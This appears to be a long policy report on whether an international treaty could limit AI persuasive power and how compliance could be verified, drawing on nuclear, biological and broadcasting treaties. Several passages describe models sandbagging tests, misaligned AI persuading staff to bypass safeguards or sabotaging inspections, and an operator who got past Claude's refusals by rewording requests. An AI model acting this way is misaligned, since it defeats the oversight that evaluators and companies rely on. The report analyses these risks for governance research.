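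The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site. Its method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could match that at a calibrated site without sending foreign staff to every test. With CORRTEX, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb could also change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

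In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions. In Nevada, American cable measurements reportedly put an American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. US officials said the test was legal, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had estimated 140 kilotons from far away. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives 113 kilotons for the explosion in Kazakhstan, calculated from seismic waves. The two experiments confirmed that explosions of the same size looked bigger in seismic measurements at the Soviet site.

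In February 1990, the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence had suggested some Soviet tests were too large. New protocols followed in June and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, provided for both seismic monitoring and on-site measurement when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

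Both sides had also accepted that a bomb could be slightly stronger than its designers intended. They agreed in the 1970s that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would lead to consultations but not count as violations. A persuasion treaty could use a similar rule for a model that unexpectedly scored a point over the limit. The developer would then have to withdraw or change the model because, unlike an explosion, it would continue to breach the limit for as long as people used it.

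### What carries over to persuasion

Calibration is the most useful practice to copy. Testing a frozen reference model in every country would show how strongly each audience responds to it, much as a calibration explosion shows how strongly a site transmits seismic waves. The parties should run these tests before the limit takes effect. If the results were released only after ratification, a party could refuse to ratify because it lacked them. The treaty text should also specify how to correct for differences between audiences, because in the nuclear case one side chose its own corrections and then used the results to accuse the other.

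The yield of a nuclear test is a physical quantity with a true value. Scientists with access to the test site can measure it to within about 10% by analysing the explosion's radioactive products. Seismologists could therefore learn how wrong their estimates had been. Nobody has an independent way to measure a model's persuasive power. A second trial on people can show that the first gave an unusual result, but it is another estimate of the same kind.

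Correcting a persuasion score for the audience also differs from correcting a seismic reading for rock. The cold rock under Kazakhstan changed the reading without changing the explosion. If Brazilians are easier to persuade than Britons, a model changes more minds in Brazil, and correcting for this removes part of the danger from the score. The correction makes sense if a treaty is meant to compare models, but less sense if it is meant to protect people. A limit that moves with the reference model's score has the same weakness.

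The biggest difference is that other countries can detect an explosion. In 1985, instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. The Office of Technology Assessment found no credible way to hide a test above 10 kilotons, which is far below the treaty's limit. A model sends out no comparable signal, so its persuasive power shows only when someone tests or uses it, and the people it persuades may not notice.

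The nuclear treaty could therefore limit tests instead of warheads, and both countries kept the larger warheads they already had. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, describes the benefit as ending tests of "new or existing" weapons above the fractional-megaton range. This restrained new designs because governments are reluctant to rely on a large warhead that nobody has tested. An AI developer, however, can learn how persuasive its model is from ordinary conversations with users, without doing anything another state would recognise as a test.

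### A ban based on purpose

Drafters could avoid setting a numerical limit by prohibiting a purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It does not cap how deadly a germ may be, so a laboratory may keep even anthrax to develop a vaccine, though not to make a weapon.

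A similar persuasion treaty would allow a health ministry's truthful vaccine chatbot and prohibit the same model from running a covert campaign abroad. Nobody would need to decide whether 15 points is too many. But inspectors would have to establish what a government intended, and the biological convention has no inspectors. Under that convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

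The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role in 1992. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI developers could make the same objection to inspections that might expose their model weights.

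Germs give inspectors some physical evidence of purpose. Tonnes of anthrax are hard to explain as vaccine research, and doctors in Sverdlovsk kept tissue samples that later helped to show how the victims had died. An AI model is a file that a clinic and a propaganda unit can use equally well, and inspectors can learn little about its owner's plans by counting copies.

The biological ban also has a clearer moral boundary. Hardly any government defends germ warfare, but nearly all governments try to influence foreign opinion, many of them openly. A persuasion treaty based on purpose would have to specify which of these efforts are illegitimate.

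### The 1936 treaty on radio propaganda

On 23 September 1936, 28 countries signed the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* in Geneva. Article 1 required them to stop radio broadcasts from their territory that would incite people anywhere to acts "incompatible with the internal order or the security of a territory". Other articles covered incitement to war and harmful statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false.

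These rules limited how radio was used. A capability limit would have capped transmitter power, which engineers can measure in watts. Persuasion has no such unit, and transmitter power doesn't measure it, because even a very strong signal won't make dull programmes persuasive.

The treaty did not cover some of the countries that mattered most. Italy left the conference, Hungary withheld its signature and the Soviet Union signed with reservations, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). Britain's prime minister confirmed to Parliament that Germany had not signed either (Hansard, 1938). United Nations records list 21 states that had fully joined by early 1940, including Britain, France, India, Brazil and Egypt, but not the United States or Japan. A year after the treaty entered into force, Grandin wrote in *The Political Use of the Radio* (1939) that broadcasting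 still often served "to incite hatred throughout the world".

During the Cold War, Soviet bloc countries joined the treaty while several Western countries moved to leave it. The Soviet Union ratified in 1983, and Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Mongolia joined over the next two years. The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice to leave between 1982 and 1985. France explained that its new broadcasting law appeared incompatible with the treaty, but the UN record contains no reason for the others. Western governments may have feared that the Soviet bloc would use the treaty against their foreign radio services. This fear can't fully explain the Dutch decision, because the Dutch notice arrived 18 days before the Soviet ratification papers.

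The new members also weakened enforcement. The treaty let any party take a dispute to arbitration or court, but the Soviet Union and its allies refused to be bound by this unless every party to the dispute agreed. The Soviet Union also reserved the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests. The treaty is still in force and gained a member, Liberia, as recently as 2005, but it has little practical influence on international broadcasting.

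Of the three treaties, this one is closest in subject to persuasion, but its definition is vague. Article 1 can apply to true broadcasts as well as false ones. An accurate report of a massacre might incite people against the government responsible, and that government could call the report a threat to internal order. A treaty against AI "manipulation" would allow the same complaint unless it defined the term by the methods a model uses rather than by the unrest that follows.

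Evidence was much easier to collect for radio than it would be for chatbots, because anyone with a receiver could write down a broadcast and everyone who tuned in heard the same words. Chatbot conversations are private and can differ for each user, so investigators would need users to share them or a company to hand over its records.

An efficacy limit would avoid the argument about content, but some governments might support one mainly because it could ban a chatbot that was unusually good at telling citizens the truth about their government.

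## Whether one state could confirm another's compliance

Suppose the United States and China ratified the draft rule with its 15-point limit, and each announced that its models stay below it. That announcement contains four claims, and the other side would want proof of each:

1. The state has declared every model that the treaty covers.
2. The model that inspectors tested is the one in use.
3. The test brought out the model's full persuasive ability.
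4. Nobody has made the model more persuasive since the test.

A state could cheat on any of the four claims. If inspectors were 90% sure of each claim and their doubts were unrelated, they would be only about 66% sure that all four were true (0.9⁴). A bigger persuasion trial would make the score more precise but would not make inspectors more confident in the first, second or fourth claim.

Since 2024, researchers have published detailed plans for verifying AI agreements, mostly agreements that would limit computing power. The proposed methods range from satellite photographs to cryptography and suit some of these claims much better than others.

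### Finding undeclared models

Inspectors can't search a whole country for a model file, so most plans rely on finding the chips that train and run models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. The treaty sets its training limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

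| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training, including any further training of older models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Developers report it first, and inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Keeping chips together or linked | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared sites that inspectors can visit |

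Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group of chips too small to declare could not do prohibited training in a reasonable time. The draft would prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best in August 2025, because its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three other proposals with strict training limits, which are 10 to 1,000 times higher than the draft's.

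The MIRI team would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but thinks nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training. A persuasion treaty would use the kind of limit the team avoided, although each model could at least be tested after training.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide chip control into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring declared ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to stay feasible because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and inspectors can watch each declared site. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as sites get smaller.

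A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. One satellite image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state that tried could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and they estimate that public information leaves roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether heat, sound or images would reveal an undersea data centre.

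A persuasion campaign wouldn't need to go to such trouble. Suppose one H100 running a small open model can write 2,000 words a second across many conversations at once. In the June 2026 contest with human experts, the AI wrote about 1,800 words per conversation. At that length, 16 chips could handle about 1.5 million conversations a day. If a scoring model picked the best of 12 drafts for every reply, they could still handle nearly 130,000 a day, not counting the computing the scorer needs. According to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so 16 would use about as much as 16 homes. Sixteen chips is also just within the number that MIRI's draft allows people to keep undeclared.

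Inspectors would have to know where to look. An earlier MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, provides for up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected sites per country each year. A majority of a 15-member council would have to approve each one, and the host country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A country could not dismantle a large data centre in that time, but it could easily wipe a disk. A model like Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Under the November 2025 draft, challenge inspections need approval by consensus from a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of its own sites.

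People may be a better source of evidence than buildings. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is secretly doing prohibited AI research, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US securities regulator's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's earlier text also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

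These programmes work best against large projects. If each insider has a 1% chance per year of reporting a violation, a secret project with 500 staff has a 99% chance of being exposed within a year, but one with ten staff has only about a 10% chance. Training a leading model from scratch takes hundreds of people, while ten might be enough to adapt an open model for persuasion. A government would also choose those ten for their loyalty.

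### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Inspectors can't identify the model they tested from its product name. The name refers to a service that combines a model's weights with hidden instructions, filters and settings, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analysed 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI supplies to identify the configuration behind a reply. Over two months, none of the six model names checked referred to a stable configuration, even when the name included a date that was supposed to fix the version. Many of the changes may have been harmless, such as new server software, but an outsider could not tell whether they were.

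One remedy is to send the service the same questions regularly and look for changes in its answers. This can work without the provider's help, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a dishonest provider could tune a new version to answer the expected questions as the old one did.

Secure hardware gives stronger evidence. It relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. It also needs a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only agreed software and signs a statement of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how the two can link a test result to later use:

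1. The sealed environment proves that it is running the agreed software.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the testers send in their encrypted test. Neither side sees the other's material.
3. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the model's hash to the test and the result.
4. When someone later uses the model, the hardware signs another statement that ties the reply to the same model and test result.

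This procedure could verify only part of a persuasion trial, because the result also depends on people outside the computer. The hardware could prove that a certain model wrote every message in 3,300 conversations, but not that the participants were real, that they rated their opinions honestly or that the testers recorded the ratings correctly. Rival institutes would still have to run parallel trials to confirm those points.

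The signed statement also has to cover more than the weights, because adding a scorer doesn't change them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outside observation generally can't show which part of a service someone has changed. It proposes that the hardware's signed statement also cover the filters, the rules for selecting words and the software that delivers the replies, and that providers keep a tamper-evident log of every change. But an operator could still generate 12 signed replies, choose among them on a separate computer, and send the user only the chosen one, with its valid signature.

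Some of this technology is already on sale. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Companies could apply the same methods at scale today. Harack considers current secure hardware probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart share this doubt about existing AI chips.

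Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both countries guard. The developer's own computers would first record a cryptographic commitment to the model, which fixes its contents without revealing them. The developer would later bring the model to the neutral site, where software would check it against the commitment, run the test and release only the result. This would protect the developer's secrets and stop a state from swapping in a weaker model after making the commitment. But a state could commit to a weak model from the start and run a stronger one elsewhere, so the problem of undeclared models would remain.

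### Judging whether the test found everything

A high score shows that a model is persuasive, but a low score could mean that the model is unpersuasive or that the test is weak. According to Scher, it is not currently feasible to put an upper bound on what an AI model can do. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested or deliberately underperform, and testers have no reliable way to rule this out.

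The draft rule's testers would have three months to strengthen a model, but a government that wanted to use it would have years, more staff and possibly millions of conversations from its own services. Inspectors would therefore want to know what the developer had already found out. They could review its records in four steps:

1. The developer keeps a signed, unalterable log of its code, training runs and internal tests.
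2. Inspectors choose which entries to examine, without warning.
3. An AI tool reads those entries and reports only whether they show training or testing for persuasion.
4. Inspectors interview the staff who did the work and compare their accounts with the log.

Parts of this procedure are already in use elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors access to a site's records and the right to interview its staff, and software companies use AI to look for security flaws in code. Proving that the log is complete is harder. Scher also warns that the AI reviewer might be easy to trick or might try to sabotage the inspection. Methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before inspectors could rely on them.

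Persuasion records are also hard to interpret because ordinary business data can look the same. A set of political conversations labelled with changes of opinion would be hard to pass off as business data. But a company that sells insurance through a chatbot has conversations labelled with who bought a policy, which are legal and useful for training a persuader. Records with no sign of persuasion training wouldn't prove compliance either, since one version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, apparently without OpenAI trying to make it so.

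Inspectors could also require several employees from different departments to sign a statement that they know of no hidden tests or stronger versions. Scher considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They might work better at a company, where signing a false statement could lead to prison, than in a military unit whose commander had ordered the deception.

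### Keeping a tested model unchanged

On a declared server with secure hardware, a change to the weights would show up at once as a different hash. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the change made the model more persuasive. The greater danger is a copy on another computer, where a little extra training might be enough to make the model more persuasive.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) it reads. Suppose a state wanted to turn an open model with 70 billion parameters into a scorer. It could use 56,283 conversations, as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025, with about 2,000 tokens in each. That makes 113 million tokens, so the training would take

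6 × 70 billion × 113 million ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is about 1/200 of the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report. At the speeds the MIRI team assumes, 16 H100s would finish in under an hour.

The main proposals for monitoring chips were not designed to catch such a small job. In "compute accounting", a data centre logs everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers they trust. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 280,000 of them, or 4%, which careful accounting might reveal. Training the scorer would use about 13, so the accounts would have to be accurate to two parts in a million to reveal it.

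Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data flow especially promising. Inspectors would let, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. The chips could still run a chatbot, but they couldn't efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. Training the scorer wouldn't require those other chips, because 128 could do it in about six minutes if they shared the work perfectly.

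Chips could also be designed to run only models that inspectors have approved. The closest precedent is copy protection for films and music, which, as Scher notes, has a poor record. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require a licence for any change that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of how much computing the change takes. This wording would cover the scorer, but it wouldn't help anyone detect it.

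Collecting the conversations may leave more evidence than the training does. At £4 per participant, 56,283 conversations would cost about £225,000, and somebody might notice a company recruiting that many people to talk about politics. A government with a popular chatbot of its own could avoid recruiting participants by experimenting on the chatbot's users.

### Why a computing limit is easier to verify

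Inspectors can calculate the most computing power a site could have used for training if they know how many chips it has, how fast they run and for how long. They don't need to recruit anyone or agree on what counts as an expert debater. Training a leading model also takes months, so inspectors have a chance to detect it before anyone can use the model.

Inspectors would have far less time to check compliance with a persuasion limit. The draft rule's test would take more than three months, but a provider can replace a model in a day. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered its users, then withdrew it within four days. A test that started on the day of release would have ended long after the withdrawal. Inspectors could require providers to complete the test before every update, but this would delay security fixes.

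Openly released models make the difference larger. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's 10²⁴ limit and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think a treaty could prevent large modifications. Preventing large modifications would be enough for a limit on superintelligence, if becoming superintelligent takes an enormous amount of extra training, but not for a limit on persuasion, where small modifications matter. A government might declare its models honestly without knowing what one of its contractors had done with a downloaded one.

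The MIRI team also thinks it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. Persuasion happens when a model is running, so checking for it is the harder task.

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, according to estimates that the MIRI team cites, so a fixed computing limit allows more capable models every year. A persuasion limit would not become outdated in this way, because it would apply to the ability itself. That ability matters more than the amount of computing used, but inspectors could hardly check it, whereas they can check computing.

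### More assurance, fewer secrets

Each of these methods requires a state to reveal something. Writing on the national security site War on the Rocks, Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that this requirement could defeat AI verification even if the technology works. Daley begins with early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help distinguish bomb tests from earthquakes but would also create opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

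Daley describes a loop in which inspectors ask for access, but access reveals secrets, so the inspected state restricts it. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the resulting doubts to demand stricter proof, which requires more access. Better technology can make this worse, because an AI system that detects cheating in a series of routine reports may also infer from them how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A state also has to consider what a future AI could learn from data that inspectors store today.

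The agreement Daley has in mind would only require the two countries to declare and monitor large training runs. A persuasion limit would require more access. Inspectors can learn a lot about computing from power meters and activity logs, but the draft rule would require giving testers the model itself, without its safety training. For a military model, the instructions and training conversations could show which countries and groups the government wanted to influence. Few governments would accept that, and refusing wouldn't prove that they were cheating.

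More optimistic researchers have two main replies. Harack's is that computers can check a secret without revealing it. A human inspector would remember other things they saw, but both sides can examine a program line by line to make sure it releases only the answer. This suits a persuasion limit fairly well, since the answer could be as short as "below 15". Harack also led a 2025 Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance*. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to it, the study analysed several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

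The second reply is that no single method has to be perfect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three monitor the chips through security features inside them, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would catch it (1 − 0.7⁶).

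That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, but a state that hides its chips well is probably also good at vetting its staff. More importantly for persuasion, Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months. If a team used 16 chips in an unmarked office, the three chip layers would have nothing to detect. The three layers that rely on people would have a 66% chance of detecting the team on the same assumption, but the actual chance would probably be much lower because so few people would know about the work.

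Researchers largely agree on what is ready:

| Source | Usable now or soon | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections of data centres | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Monitoring chips in ways that a state can't get around |
| Scher and colleagues | Locating large data centres and stationing inspectors in them | Secure remote monitoring of chips, perhaps two to five years away |
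| Scher | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence and signed statements | Checking what chips are used for |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Finding most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, if nobody conceals them | Finding smaller or deliberately hidden sites |
| Harack | Confidential tests of commercial models | Protecting state secrets from other great powers |

Daley and the optimists agree on some points. Daley wants tools that separate proof of compliance from all other information, which Harack hopes to build, and both doubt that today's versions would survive an attack by a major power. They differ mainly on whether better tools would ease political tensions. Harack's case is strong for commercial models, whose owners already let outsiders test them and could win customers by proving claims about their products. Daley's case is stronger for military models, because a general who suspects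 a hidden flaw in the secure hardware has no reason to risk using it.

### Three cases

A state's ability to confirm another's compliance depends on the kind of model. A public chatbot is the most promising case, because foreign testers can buy access to it and its owner wants customers to trust it. Testers could probably become fairly confident that a particular version was below the limit, but not that later versions would be. To check a military model, a state would have to rely on spies and defectors. A small open model that someone has adapted in private is almost impossible to verify, and it might be persuasive enough to make checking the other two kinds less useful.

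| Case | Claim | Best method | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Declared | Public releases, company records and staff reports | The company may keep stronger versions for internal use |
| | Same model as tested | Secure hardware that signs every reply | A scorer on another computer could choose among the signed replies |
| | Full ability tested | A long test without safety training, plus records and interviews | Someone may find better instructions later |
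| | Not strengthened | A log of every change, with repeat trials | Updates take days and trials take months |
| Military model | Declared | Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Small sites and loyal staff can keep a secret |
| | Same model as tested | A sealed commitment and a test in a neutral data centre | The state may submit a decoy |
| | Full ability tested | Interviews and a confidential review of records | Secrecy may rule out both |
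| | Not strengthened | Inspectors at declared sites | Copies may exist elsewhere |
| Small adapted open model | Declared | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Very few people need to know about it |
| | Same model as tested | Comparing hashes if investigators obtain a copy | Other copies may differ |
| | Full ability tested | Testing the public original with a scorer and extra training | The owner may have better data |
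| | Not strengthened | Investigating after a tip-off | An hour of training leaves almost no trace |

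## Whether persuasion should be a treaty limit, and what could replace one

Weak verification counts against a limit on AI persuasion, but it doesn't settle whether states should want one. They have signed rules before that they could barely check, including the ban on biological weapons. The argument for a limit has five premises:

1. Strongly persuasive AI could cause severe harm.
2. The harm would be hard to reverse.
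3. Rules on use would not be enough to prevent it.
4. Testers can measure persuasive power well enough to enforce a limit.
5. States would be better off if all of them held back than if none did.

Someone could accept everything here about harm and still prefer a different kind of treaty, because measurement and mutual restraint are separate problems.

### Whether the harm would be severe

Elections are the most obvious route to severe harm. Simon describes an experiment during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video adverts do.

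Karnofsky looked for AI capabilities with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. He put persuasion on his list but found the harm of a manipulated election hard to quantify. Average effects can also understate the danger to the people most at risk. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. Trials on paid adult volunteers would leave out most of these people.

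The best evidence on the other side is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed opinions. They also cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about one conversation in 10,000. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

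Velez and colleagues accept that a small effect could matter in a close election. Suppose 3 million of a country's 10 million voters use a chatbot that covertly moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. Those 30,000 voters would change the winning margin by 60,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. The 1% matches the experiment's estimate for a hypothetical vote. That estimate could be due to chance, and the researchers would expect a smaller effect in a high-profile race.

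A model that could sway the few people who control it would not need to reach millions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend could influence the people who audit them. Karnofsky worries that such a system might persuade a company's employees to bypass the company's safety and security protections. He sees a jump in the cost-effectiveness of ordinary persuasion as an early warning of this risk.

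Companies can reduce the risk by having several people make each decision. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of talking any one manager into removing a safeguard. If one manager decides, the risk is 10%. If three of five managers must agree, and the model's chance of persuading each is independent of the others, the risk falls below 1%. The actual risk could be higher, because an argument that works on one manager may well work on the others.

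The draft rule would do little about this danger. It requires a test before release, but a company's staff may work with a model for months before then. The test also measures how well the model persuades strangers with no reason to be suspicious, which may be a poor guide to how well it persuades a trained auditor.

### Whether people could undo the damage

Mowshowitz argues that AI persuasion could be impossible to stop once it started, because the AI would have talked the people who might stop it out of doing so. This argument is convincing for a model at OpenAI's old critical level, which could presumably also hide how persuasive it was from the people it talked to. It is much weaker for a model that moves opinion by 15 points, since most people who talked to that model could still object.

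At ordinary levels of persuasion, changes in opinion fade faster than their consequences. AI's effect on policy views mostly disappeared within ten months, but a government elected in the meantime would still be in office. Courts can sometimes intervene, as Romania's constitutional court did in December 2024 when it annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The annulment itself provoked protests.

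Some new evidence supports the view that society will adapt to persuasive AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%, and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Telling participants which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection.

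This is a large benefit from a few sentences, but participants read the warning just before the conversation, and a covert operator would not show one. Schools or broadcasters could give the same advice, though the experiments don't show how long it would keep working. An operator could also make up for a halved effect by reaching twice as many people.

Labelling messages as AI-generated may not be a substitute for the warning. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels have not reduced the messages' persuasive impact. The warning may have worked better because it made people aware that the writer might have a motive, whereas a label only identifies the writer.

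### Whether rules on use are enough

AI companies already restrict political persuasion. Anthropic, for example, prohibits using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence politics or spread misleading information about voting. It uses automated classifiers to look for violations, and a team investigates coordinated abuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company disrupted. Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around a block on access from Iran. One operator built a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X and targeting data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. When Claude refused a request, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

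Enforcement still had some effect. Anthropic closed the accounts, in several cases before the operation had built an audience, and most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported bans on two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. But companies can count only the operations they find, and those they miss may be more skilful.

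Companies' rules also apply only to their own customers. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), an opinion column, reports a warning from UK researchers that anyone seeking to create political unrest could use a cheaper open-source model. This is the strongest reason to think that use rules alone will fail, but a capability limit has the same problem, since inspectors would have little chance of finding a small model that someone had adapted in private.

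An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn nevertheless thought it reasonable for OpenAI to rely on its terms of service. The researcher considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than the risk of helping someone with a chemical attack. That description is fair, because the same capability can promote either vaccines or a sham cure.

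### Karnofsky's case for wide permission

Karnofsky raises a different problem with restrictions, which is that only law-abiding people obey them. If companies prohibit political persuasion, the main users of persuasive AI may be people willing to break the rules or steal a model. He suggests that in some cases it might be best to allow persuasion widely, so that rule-breakers have no special advantage.

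Allowing every party to use AI persuasion would remove the advantage of breaking a ban, but it could give a larger advantage to the party with more money. Suppose two parties compete for undecided voters, and AI conversations persuade 3% of the people they reach. Under a ban, a party that breaks the rules and reaches 100,000 people gains 3,000 votes. If AI is allowed and both parties reach 100,000, their gains cancel out. But if one party can afford to reach a million people while its rival reaches 100,000, it gains 30,000 votes to its rival's 3,000.

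Karnofsky acknowledges that widely permitting AI persuasion could make it easier to turn wealth or computing power into political power. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even with equal access, the companies that build the models would still have power, since they could decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with better-funded rivals.

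The low cost of AI persuasion may matter less than it seems. Simon cites an estimate that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, AI would cut the cost per persuaded voter by a quarter to a half, but a campaign's budget would still limit how many people it could reach.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Wide permission would suit companies that sell persuasive models, but his argument about rule-breakers doesn't depend on who makes it, and it also applies to a treaty limit. If honest states kept their models below 15 points and a cheating state did not, the cheating state would have the most persuasive model. One advantage of a limit over a use rule is that there would be fewer highly persuasive models to steal.

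### Whether a limit is measurable and worth having

Persuasion is measurable in the narrow sense that testers can produce a repeatable score if they fix the comparator, draw many topics at random and recruit enough people. That score is a much poorer guide to harm. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use as well as how well it works. A test of the model alone cannot measure that frequency, because it depends on the service and its owner.

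Many useful laws restrict something measurable that only roughly tracks the danger, as speed limits do, and defenders of a persuasion limit can cite them as precedent. But researchers have established how drivers' speeds relate to deaths, and nobody has established how persuasion scores relate to harm.

The case for mutual restraint is that rival campaigns partly cancel out, so if all states held back, they could spend less and be no worse off. Google DeepMind makes the related point that some safety measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

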